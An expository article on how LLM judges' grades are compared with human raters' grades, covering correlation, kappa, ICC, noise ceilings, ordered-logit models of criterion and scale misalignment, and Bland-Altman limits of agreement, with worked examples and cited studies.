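# How LLM judges disagree with human raters: criteria, rating scales and score distributions

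## How a model's grades are checked against people's grades

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted to grade text such as an essay, a summary, a chatbot's answer or a solution to an exam question. Human grading is slow and expensive, and there is now far more machine-written text than people can grade. Developers therefore use judges to compare models, and researchers use them to score benchmark answers. The practice has spread quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies in medicine alone that used an LLM judge: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

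To check whether an LLM judge grades as people would, researchers usually have people and the judge grade the same sample of texts, then compute a number for how well the two sets of grades match. Very often that number is a correlation. A judge's grades can correlate well with people's even if the judge gives weight to different qualities, grades everything a point lower, or gives the same middling score far more often than any group of people would.

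### A validation study, step by step

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, is a good example because it reports nearly every step. The items (the texts to grade) were 45 solutions to exam-style law cases. People wrote 30 of them, half with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. The rubric, or written grading instructions, divides 100 points among ten criteria, such as the correctness of the result and the handling of the facts. The total converts to the German scale of 0 to 18 grade points, on which 4 is a pass. Many other studies use a 1-to-5 scale.

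Three reviewers graded each solution independently, and their average served as the reference grade. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and the text to grade, and scored the text with the same rubric as the reviewers. On the 30 human-written solutions, the correlation between the judge's grades and the reviewers' averages was 0.76.

Averaging the three human grades hides how much the graders disagreed. On a typical solution, the highest and lowest grades were 23.9 points apart out of 100. Other ways of combining human grades into a reference can give very different results. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Results also depend on who sits on the panel. Larger studies repeat the comparison across many datasets. Bavaresco (2025), for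 example, compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets.

### Correlation

Write $x_i$ for the judge's score on item $i$, $y_i$ for the human reference, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their averages, and $n$ for the number of items. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when items that score above the judge's average also score proportionally above the panel's average. Adding a constant to every judge score leaves $r$ unchanged, because the formula uses only each score's distance from its own column's average. Shrinking the spread of the judge's scores by a common factor also leaves $r$ unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

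Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing the average of their ranks. It is 1 whenever the judge and the panel put the items in the same order, however uneven the gaps between scores. Shifting all the judge's scores by a constant or squeezing them proportionally into a narrower range changes neither correlation. On a coarse scale, however, squeezing and then rounding can turn a 4 and a 5 into the same score, which usually lowers both correlations somewhat.

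*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, notes that two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator consistently scores higher than the other.

### Agreement

The simplest remedy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

An error measure, such as mean absolute error, is expressed in the units of the grading scale. It is affected both when the model grades consistently too high or too low and when it bunches its grades into too narrow a range. However, no fixed value counts as good. An error of half a point is poor if nearly all the essays deserve a 3 or a 4.

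Cohen's kappa starts from the share of items on which the two raters give exactly the same score, $p_o$, and corrects it for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k q_k$$

$p_k$ is the share of items to which the judge gives score $k$ and $q_k$ is the panel's share, so $p_e$ is how often the two would agree if each assigned scores at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Shifting or squeezing the judge's scores changes kappa, because both alter which scores match. Kappa also requires categories, so it can't be computed directly against an averaged human score such as 3.67. Researchers therefore round the average, compute kappa with each human separately, or reduce the scale to pass and fail.

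Plain kappa treats a miss by one point exactly like a miss by four. The quadratically weighted form charges each miss by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,O_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,p_j q_k}$$

where $O_{jk}$ is the share of items that the judge scores $j$ and the panel scores $k$. A little algebra turns this into a more revealing expression, with $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations:

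$$\kappa_w = r\cdot\frac{2 s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Weighted kappa is Pearson's correlation times a penalty factor, which is 1 only if the model's grades and people's grades have the same average and the same spread. A difference in averages lowers the factor through the last term, and a difference in spread lowers it through the mismatch between $s_x$ and $s_y$.

Krippendorff's alpha is built on disagreement:

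$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numeric scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings from the whole pool. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is popular when not every rater grades every item. Shifting or compressing one rater's scores affects alpha much as it affects weighted kappa.

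Last comes the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which splits the variance of the scores into parts. The version for absolute agreement, known as ICC(2,1), is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

It is the share of all variation that comes from real differences between the items. Differences in raters' general strictness go into $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and lower the figure, so a shift changes it. A squeeze goes into the error term and changes it too. In practice one estimates the parts from the mean squares of a two-way analysis of variance, $MS_R$ for items, $MS_C$ for raters and $MS_E$ for the remainder, with $k$ raters:

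$$\text{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_C-MS_E)}$$

Another version, ICC(3,1), measures consistency and leaves out the rater term, so it doesn't change if one rater's scores all shift by the same amount. If a paper reports only "ICC", readers can't tell which version it used.

A made-up example shows how far these can differ. A panel grades ten essays on a seven-point scale, giving three of them a 2, four a 4 and three a 6. Judge A grades every essay one point higher than the panel does, so its scores are 3, 5 and 7. Judge B's scores are half as far from the midpoint of 4 as the panel's, so they are 3, 4 and 5.

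| Statistic | Judge A: shifted up by 1 | Judge B: squeezed by half |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman $\rho$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 40% |
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Quadratically weighted $\kappa$ | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's $\alpha$ (numeric) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Both correlations are perfect for both judges. The three statistics at the bottom are at least 0.8 for both judges, which most readers would take as strong agreement, even though Judge A never gives the same score as the panel. Agreement statistics always depend partly on the items being scored, and these essays differ so much in quality that a one-point offset is small by comparison. If the variance of the panel's scores were 0.5 instead of 2.4, the same offset would give a weighted kappa of 0.50.

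Plain kappa has a similar problem when nearly every item gets the same label. Two raters then often agree by chance, and a few disagreements can lower kappa steeply. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give an example with 100 items, 10 of which meet a criterion. A judge that finds 5 of the 10 and makes no other mistakes has 95% accuracy and a kappa of about 0.64, while a judge that always answers "no" has 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction in which two annotators gave mostly top marks, rejects kappa as unstable for this reason and relies on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently.

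### Why no judge can reach 1

People do not agree with each other, or even with themselves, and this puts a limit on the agreement any judge can achieve. Suppose that each human score is the item's real quality plus some random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the real quality. If the judge's errors are independent of the humans', the observed correlation is

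$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{judge}}\,R_{\text{panel}}}$$

where $R$ stands for reliability. Even a flawless judge, with $r_{\text{true}}$ and $R_{\text{judge}}$ both equal to 1, cannot get past $\sqrt{R_{\text{panel}}}$. This limit is often called the noise ceiling.

Averaging several raters raises it. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the mean of $k$ raters has $kR_1/(1+(k-1)R_1)$. In the German legal study a single reviewer had an ICC of 0.63, and the formula then gives 0.84 for the mean of three, which is what Nagl and colleagues report. The ceiling for a correlation with that mean is about $\sqrt{0.84}\approx 0.92$. Their judge's 0.76 should be read against 0.92 and not against 1. (Only roughly, since the ICC covers all 45 solutions and the 0.76 only the human-written ones.)

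A judge can agree with a human reviewer more closely than two reviewers agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, two single reviewers would correlate at 0.63, while a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{0.63}\approx 0.79$, because only the reviewer's grades would contain noise. So a judge that agrees with people better than they agree with one another may just be more consistent, not necessarily picking up on something they missed. James repeats a related warning from earlier work that agreement among annotators should not count as a hard ceiling for machine performance.

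A judge's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, makes such a comparison. Its judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with individual annotators, against 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *RouterWorld* (2026), on the routing of requests between models, reports a kappa of 0.84 between its judge and the majority vote of six experts, and a group-wide kappa of 0.84 among the experts. It concludes that the judge is as reliable as a human. This is generous, because a majority vote of six is a less noisy target than any one expert, and the experts' average pairwise kappa was 0.89.

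### The statistics in use

Thakur and colleagues warned in 2024 that LLM judges with high percentage agreement could still give scores quite different from people's. Two larger studies have since measured the gaps between agreement statistics, and both need some care to interpret.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a correct answer. To pass the first test, a judge's scores needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average scores, and 36 judges passed. For the second test, Han and colleagues took each judge's average kappa with the three annotators and subtracted the annotators' average kappa with one another (0.801 in the baseline). They then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the annotators' pairwise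 kappas. A judge failed if its average kappa was more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed.

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. This is certainly true mathematically, and they illustrate it with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 too low throughout and gets a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Their data contain no judge like this. The nine judges that failed on kappa are exactly the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, so a stricter correlation threshold of 0.825 would have passed the same 27. On this task (factual answers, three score levels, a correct answer to compare with), the two statistics ranked the judges almost identically, and the tests differed mainly in how strict their thresholds were. The kappa threshold is also a little unreliable, because three annotators yield only three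 pairwise kappas from which to estimate a standard deviation. Mixtral-8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

Four of the 27 judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, by over one standard deviation. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than people or are overlooking real differences of opinion. The noise ceiling suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a rater with little random error would get this result anyway.

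Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The judges' rate of exact match with the human verdicts was on average 38.6 percentage points higher than their kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched 84.9% of the verdicts.

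Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third with three possible verdicts. The arithmetic does not bear this out. It follows from the definition of kappa that

$$p_o-\kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1-p_o)}{1-p_e}$$

and with 85% agreement and a chance rate of one third the gap should be 7.5 points, for a kappa of about 0.78. The likelier culprit is ties. Exact match in this study leaves out the items on which the humans declared a tie, while kappa apparently keeps them, so the two figures describe different sets of items. On RewardBench, a benchmark with two possible labels and no human ties, the formula predicts an average gap of about 9 points and the study found about 10. The 38.6 points are a fair warning that a headline percentage and a kappa from the same benchmark can be worlds apart. They do not measure how much of the judges' agreement was luck.

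The study's title refers to another, better-supported finding. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time it ran (a test-retest reliability of 0.992), but those verdicts depended strongly on which answer came first. A model's consistency with itself is therefore no evidence that it agrees with people. A good result on one benchmark also did not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

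### Which figures to report

Nagl and colleagues report several statistics and explain the purpose of each. Pearson and Spearman correlations show whether the judge orders the solutions as the reviewers do, which matters because the benchmark exists to rank systems. The mean absolute error catches a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, which can keep a high correlation "while sitting far from the human scale". Cohen's kappa measures agreement on pass or fail, the central decision in German grading, because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) measure how well the reviewers agree with each other, which sets the ceiling for the judge's agreement with them.

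| GPT-5.4-mini against the reviewers' average | 30 human-written solutions | 15 LLM-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman $\rho$ | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error (of 100 points) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Pass/fail $\kappa$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |

On the human-written solutions, the judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. The error of 10.8 points came from scoring some solutions higher than the reviewers did and others lower, not from general strictness. These differences cancel out in the average, so reporting only the average difference would have hidden the error.

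The same study also contains a much clearer example of conflicting statistics than the 27 of 36. Five other judges graded the same output from the 12 competing AI systems. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, ranked the systems almost as GPT-5.4-mini did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but it passed 88% of the solutions, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Rao and Callison-Burch, who surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges, point out that when every verdict is a yes or a no, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are equal, and so are three other coefficients often reported with them (Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation). Reporting all five therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one. Kappa does add information. It equals the other coefficients if the judge and the human say "yes" equally often and is otherwise closer to zero, so the gap reflects how far the judge's rate of "yes" differs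 from the human's. For example, if both say "yes" to 40 items, both say "no" to 30, only the judge says "yes" to 20 and only the human says "yes" to 10, the correlation is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400.

On a 1-to-5 scale the coefficients again differ, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another coefficient that accounts for the order of the scores. For continuous scores, they say the different correlations may be informative side by side. They also ask authors to state how they combined the criteria of a rubric. In their example, a common, easy criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare, hard one has 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.55, while pooling all the decisions into one table gives about 0.85, because most of the decisions come from the easy criterion. Authors could report either figure in an abstract as the agreement between judge and humans.

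## Three kinds of disagreement that a correlation can hide

Agreement statistics measure how far a judge's scores are from a panel's but give little idea of the cause, and judges that go wrong in different ways can have nearly the same figures. Suppose a panel gives eight answers the scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, and three LLM judges then score the same answers.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
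|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | long | short | medium | long | medium | short | medium | medium |
| Panel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Judge B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Judge A's score is 2 plus half the panel's score, with half points allowed, so it scores weak answers higher than the panel does and the best one slightly lower. Judge B scores long answers one point higher than the panel does, short answers one point lower, and the rest the same. Judge C gives every answer either a 2 or a 4.

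| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact agreement | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Quadratically weighted $\kappa$ | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Average score (panel: 3.0) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation (panel: 1.22) | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Judge A has a perfect correlation with the human raters but the worst mean absolute error and weighted kappa of the three judges. Judges B and C have nearly the same values in the first three rows. However, padding an answer would raise its score under Judge B, while Judge C's scores show no sign that padding would help.

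### Perceived quality and cutoffs

Describing these differences exactly requires a model that separates how good an answer seems to a rater from the number the rater then gives it. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ratings that have a natural order. Each answer has a latent quality $Z^h$, which stands for how good it seems to the panel and which nobody observes directly. The panel turns this quality into a score by means of cutoffs. A five-point scale has four of them, $\alpha_1<\alpha_2<\alpha_3<\alpha_4$, and the probability that a human rater gives a score of $k$ or lower is

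$$P(Y^h\le k)=\sigma(\alpha_k-Z^h),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability of a given score is the difference between two neighbouring values of this expression. When $Z^h$ equals the cutoff $\alpha_k$, a score above $k$ is as likely as a score of $k$ or below.

The judge has its own cutoffs, $\eta_k$, and its own latent quality, $Z^l$, which can depart from the panel's:

$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma^\top X,\qquad P(Y^l\le k)=\sigma(\eta_k-Z^l)$$

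Here $X$ is a list of measurable features of the answer, such as its length, and $\gamma$ holds a weight for each feature. The number $\beta$ is how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality as the panel sees them. (To speak of what a judge "perceives" is shorthand. $Z^l$ is the quantity that accounts for the judge's scores in the model, and nothing inside the language model need correspond to it.)

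Suppose the panel's cutoffs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A human rater then gives an answer with $Z^h=0$ a 3 with probability 0.46, a 2 or a 4 with probability 0.22 each, and a 1 or a 5 with probability 0.05 each. Suppose a judge has the same cutoffs and $\beta=1$, but also puts a weight of 1 on a feature that equals 1 for long answers and 0 for all others. If the answer is long, the judge's latent quality is 1 instead of 0, a 4 becomes as likely as a 3 (0.38 each), and the expected score rises from 3.0 to about 3.5.

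Criterion misalignment means that $\gamma$ is not zero. Among answers that seem equally good to the panel, the judge systematically scores those with some feature higher or lower, as Judge B does with length.

The panel's own liking for long answers is already part of $Z^h$, so $\gamma$ records only how the judge differs from the panel, and a $\gamma$ of zero does not mean that the judge ignores length. If people give length a weight of 0.5 and the judge gives it 0.2, then (with $\beta=1$) $\gamma$ is −0.3, even though the judge rewards long answers. Polo and colleagues conclude that removing a judge's preference for something that people also value could widen the gap between them. $\gamma$ also compares the judge with the panel, not with the written rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, points out that annotators often understand the criteria differently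 from the researchers who wrote them, so a judge with a large $\gamma$ might be following the rubric more closely than the panel is.

Scale misalignment means that $\beta$ differs from 1, or that the judge's cutoffs differ from the panel's. The judge then responds to the same quality as the panel but converts it to different scores. Judge A's scores move only half as far as the panel's, which a $\beta$ below 1 or widely spaced cutoffs would produce. Judge C fits the model as an extreme case. Its lowest cutoff is so low that nothing gets a 1, its highest is so high that nothing gets a 5, and its two middle cutoffs coincide, so nothing gets a 3. The shared middle cutoff must fall between answers 4 and 5. The panel gave both a 3, but each score covers a range of quality, so answer 5 may well be slightly better.

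One combination of $\beta$ and cutoffs is not really a difference of scale. Suppose a judge perceives the same quality as the panel and uses the same cutoffs, but has twice as much random error. Its probabilities are then

$$P(Y^l\le k)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha_k-Z^h}{2}\right)$$

which is the model above with $\beta=\tfrac12$ and every cutoff halved. Both parameters now differ from the panel's, yet the judge passes from one score to the next at exactly the same quality as the panel does, only less sharply. The safer comparison is therefore between $\eta_k/\beta$ and $\alpha_k$, which are the two raters' cutoffs measured on the panel's own quality scale. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several LLM judges, uses a closely related model and interprets the slope as the judge's reliability, with the thresholds alone describing how the judge uses the scale.

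### When the distributions differ

Distributional misalignment means that the judge's scores are distributed differently from human scores. It is not a third defect of the same kind as a wrong $\gamma$ or wrong cutoffs, and the reason depends on which distribution is meant.

The pooled distribution is the histogram of all the scores a judge gives to a set of items. In the model, it depends only on the quality and features of the items, the weights and the cutoffs. If it differs from the human histogram for the same items, the judge's weights or cutoffs differ from the human ones, unless the sample is small and the difference is chance. Judge C's two-level histogram comes from its cutoffs, but a non-zero $\gamma$ can also distort the histogram. If nearly all the answers in a set are long, a judge that rewards length will give more 4s and 5s than people do. A lenient judge would do the same,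 so the mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause.

A matching histogram is weak evidence that a judge agrees with the panel. Judge B and the panel each give one 1, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, but a judge that gave the eight answers the panel's scores in reverse order (5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1) would have the same histogram and a correlation of −1 with the panel. In *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, a survey of statistical models for raters, Agresti (1992) splits agreement into the association between two raters' scores and the similarity of their overall distributions, and shows that either can be present without the other.

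The same limitation applies to latent quality when researchers compare only its distribution. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks whether a judge is reliable, then compares its estimates of latent quality with the human ones using the ratio of their ranges and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of values has to move to match the other. These are reasonable ways to compare how widely the two sets of estimates are spread, but neither depends on which answer received which value. A judge that gave the human estimates to the wrong answers would still get a perfect ratio of 1 and distance of 0.

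The item-level distribution is the spread of scores on a single item, and a judge can fail to match it even when it matches the average human score. Suppose ten out of twenty people give a poem a 2 and the other ten give it a 4, while a judge gives it a 3 on each of twenty runs. If the judge matched the human average like this for every poem in a collection, its correlation with the average would be 1 and its mean absolute error 0, and no statistic computed from averaged human scores would show that readers were split. The latent-quality model predicts the same spread for any two answers with the same $Z^h$, so it can't represent one answer being more contentious than another equally good one.

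There is some evidence that this kind of mismatch is common. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a model that allows for the quality of each summary, the severity of each rater and the position of the cutoffs, then used the leftover variation to measure how hard each summary was to rate. Human and LLM estimates correlated at 0.37 for quality but only 0.28 for difficulty, and the difficulty correlation was 0.15 when dimensions such as coherence were taken one at a time. Without the raters that fitted the model poorly, the two difficulty correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.11. Part of the gap between the quality and difficulty correlations is probably noise, since estimates based on leftover variation are less reliable than estimates of quality. Even so, knowing which summaries people liked gives little indication of which ones they found hard to rate.

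### Random inconsistency

An LLM judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response from several judges and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Repeating the rating reveals this random inconsistency, and averaging $m$ independent runs divides its variance by $m$. Averaging doesn't correct a preference for long answers or a cutoff in the wrong place, because these recur on every run.

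Research on human raters has long distinguished systematic differences between raters from inconsistency in a single rater's judgments. *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* describes a model in which a rater's leniency and unreliability both move ratings away from an ideal rating, and each has its own parameter. Agresti likewise distinguishes raters who understand the categories differently from a single rater whose judgment of the same case varies between occasions.

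A judge can give almost identical scores on repeated runs and still be badly misaligned with human raters, as Qwen 3 8B was in the study by Norman and colleagues. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine annotators and were 23 points higher than theirs on average. The mean absolute error was 27.7 points, so most of the error was in one direction. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlation, because the annotators correlated with one another at 0.967, which is unusually high for this kind of task. The study is small and its judges are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers shouldn't be generalised. But averaging more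 runs of LLaMA-3-8B would not have helped, because its scores hardly varied between runs.

Random inconsistency also makes it harder to compare the spread of human and LLM scores on a single item. Twenty people who rate a poem differ partly by chance and partly because they have different tastes, whereas twenty runs of one judge on the same prompt differ only by chance. Making the judge more random could widen its spread to match the human one without reproducing any differences in taste.

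### The argument from correlation to interchangeability

Studies that report a high correlation and then use the judge in place of people rely on an argument they rarely state. It might go as follows.

1. On a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlate highly with the panel's average.
2. A judge with a high correlation rewards the same qualities as the panel, in the same proportions.
3. It gives an answer the same number that the panel would give it.
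4. It distinguishes all the levels of quality that the panel distinguishes.
5. The panel's average is the standard that people in general would apply.
6. The answers that the judge will grade later resemble the sample.
7. So the judge can take the place of people.

If a correlation of 0.8 counts as high, all three judges in the example satisfy the first premise, but each fails a different later one.

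Judge B's scores reflect different qualities from the panel's. Despite its correlation of 0.83, it gets some comparisons backwards. The panel rates answer 6, which is short, above answer 4, which is long, while Judge B rates answer 4 higher. A developer who used Judge B to choose between two chatbots could easily pick the wordier one over the better one.

Judge A rewards the right qualities but gives the wrong numbers. Whether that matters depends on the use. For ranking the answers it doesn't matter at all. If 4 is the pass mark, Judge A passes the same three answers as the panel. If the pass mark is 3, the panel passes five answers and Judge A passes seven. (Judge B, for all its faults, passes exactly the right five.)

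Judge C fails to distinguish levels that the panel distinguishes. It gives a 2 to answers that the panel scored 1, 2 and 3, and no rule applied to its scores afterwards can separate them. Judge A's scores are also wrong, but anyone who knew its rule could recover the panel's scores from them exactly.

The premise that the panel represents people in general may be the weakest, and none of the three judges tests it. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores for the same 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The premise about later answers can also easily fail, particularly for Judge B. Its errors balance out in the sample because there are as many short answers as long ones, but once people know the judge rewards length, they will stop writing short answers.

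Medical statisticians made this argument decades ago about comparisons of measuring instruments. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94, but the smaller meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use. The correlation also depended on the sample. It was 0.88 among people with flows under 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among people above, but 0.94 when the two groups were pooled, although the meters were the same.

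Instead of the correlation, Bland and Altman proposed calculating limits of agreement, which are the average difference between the two methods plus and minus two standard deviations of the differences. The two methods are interchangeable if differences this large would cause no harm in practice. Ideally, the user decides how large a difference is tolerable before seeing the data. For the eight answers, the limits are −0.8 to 1.8 points for Judge A and −1.5 to 1.5 for both Judge B and Judge C, which is probably too wide on a five-point scale for any of the three to be acceptable.

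The limits are again the same for Judges B and C, so they measure the size of a disagreement but don't identify its kind. Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, which is more informative. For Judge A, the differences would fall on a straight line from +1.5 for the weakest answer to −0.5 for the best. This slope indicates that the judge uses too narrow a range.

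*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the probability that an LLM is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. It found that an LLM can often, but not always, be an alternative to recruiting more annotators. This probability is a better basis than a correlation for deciding whether to replace annotators. But a judge like B, which prefers long answers, could still pass the test, because a careless annotator without that preference can easily be further from the panel than Judge B is.

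### What the scores alone cannot settle

The parameters in these definitions can't always be recovered from data. For the earlier long answer with $Z^h=0$, the judge that gives length a weight of 1 has probabilities 0.02, 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.12 of giving the five scores. A lenient judge that gives length no weight, but whose cutoffs are all one unit lower than the panel's, would have the same probabilities. The two judges differ only on answers that aren't long. If every answer in a sample is long, or polite, or written by the same chatbot, the weight a judge gives that shared feature can't be distinguished from general leniency.

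When an LLM judge gives higher scores than people do, we can't tell from any set of scores whether its latent quality is higher for all answers or its cutoffs between scores are lower. Adding the same constant to the judge's latent quality and to all its cutoffs leaves the probability of each score unchanged, so Polo and colleagues have to fix one cutoff at zero before they can estimate the rest.

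Scale misalignment can also look like criterion misalignment. Judge A ignores length, yet on average it scores long answers 1.0 points higher than the panel does, short ones 0.5 higher and medium ones 0.25 higher. The gap is largest for long answers because those in this sample happen to be weak, and Judge A overrates weak answers. Comparing answers that the panel scored equally avoids mistaking this for a preference for length. The panel gave answers 4 and 5 a 3 each. Judge A also gives them equal scores, but Judge B scores the long one a point higher.

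Without a record of the answers' lengths, a reader could reasonably mistake Judge B's pattern for random error, because its scores are sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, with no bias on average. Running the judge again would help, since a preference recurs and random error mostly does not, but it would not show what the preference was for. If only one person scored each answer, Judge B's four departures could just as well be that person's mistakes.

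Judge C's scores for answers 4 and 5 are ambiguous in another way. It gives answer 4 a 2 and answer 5 a 4, while the panel gives both a 3. Answer 5 may be slightly better, Judge C may dislike long answers of middling quality, or the difference may be chance variation in a single run. Ratings from several people would show whether the panel also leans towards answer 5, and repeated runs of the judge would show whether its scores vary by chance. Separating carelessness from real differences of opinion among the human raters would require the same people to rate the same answers twice, which few studies ask them to do.

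Even with features and repeated ratings, the estimates depend on the model being roughly right. Polo and colleagues assume that they know which features belong in $X$, and leaving out one that matters can distort the other estimates. Because they observe answers without altering them, a weight on length could also reflect something that tends to accompany length, such as thoroughness. They also simulated judges whose latent quality had a curved relationship with the features instead of a linear one, with a true value of 1 for $\beta$ and for each weight in $\gamma$. The average error in $\beta$ grew from 0.01 with no curvature to 0.27 with moderate curvature and 0.96 with strong curvature, while the error in $\gamma$ stayed below 0.02. They consider $\beta$ to be of less interest, but it is one of the two things that matter for measuring scale misalignment. Results from this model are therefore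 more trustworthy on which features a judge favours than on how it uses the scale.

Finally, no comparison between a judge and a panel can detect an error that they share. If both overrate confident prose to the same degree, the comparison treats confident prose as quality. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) proves that when groups of judges are compared with external reference scores, a bias that affects all of them equally is mathematically indistinguishable from quality. He also shows that when all the scores are on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5, adding more sets of reference scores does not make it possible to estimate how strongly the reference's errors correlate with the judges' errors.

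### Other names for the same problems

The terms here are not standard, and similar ones in the literature can mean something else. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making LLM judges follow a rubric more strictly and names three failure modes: rubric instability, unverifiable reasoning and scale misalignment.

Rubric instability means that the judge's interpretation of the criteria varies with the wording of the prompt and with chance. Part of this variation is random inconsistency, and the rest is a kind of criterion misalignment in which $\gamma$ changes from one prompt to the next. Unverifiable reasoning means that the judge gives a score without evidence that anyone can check in the text. This is a serious fault in a grader, but it isn't a disagreement with people about scores, because a judge could invent a quotation and still give the same score as the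 panel.

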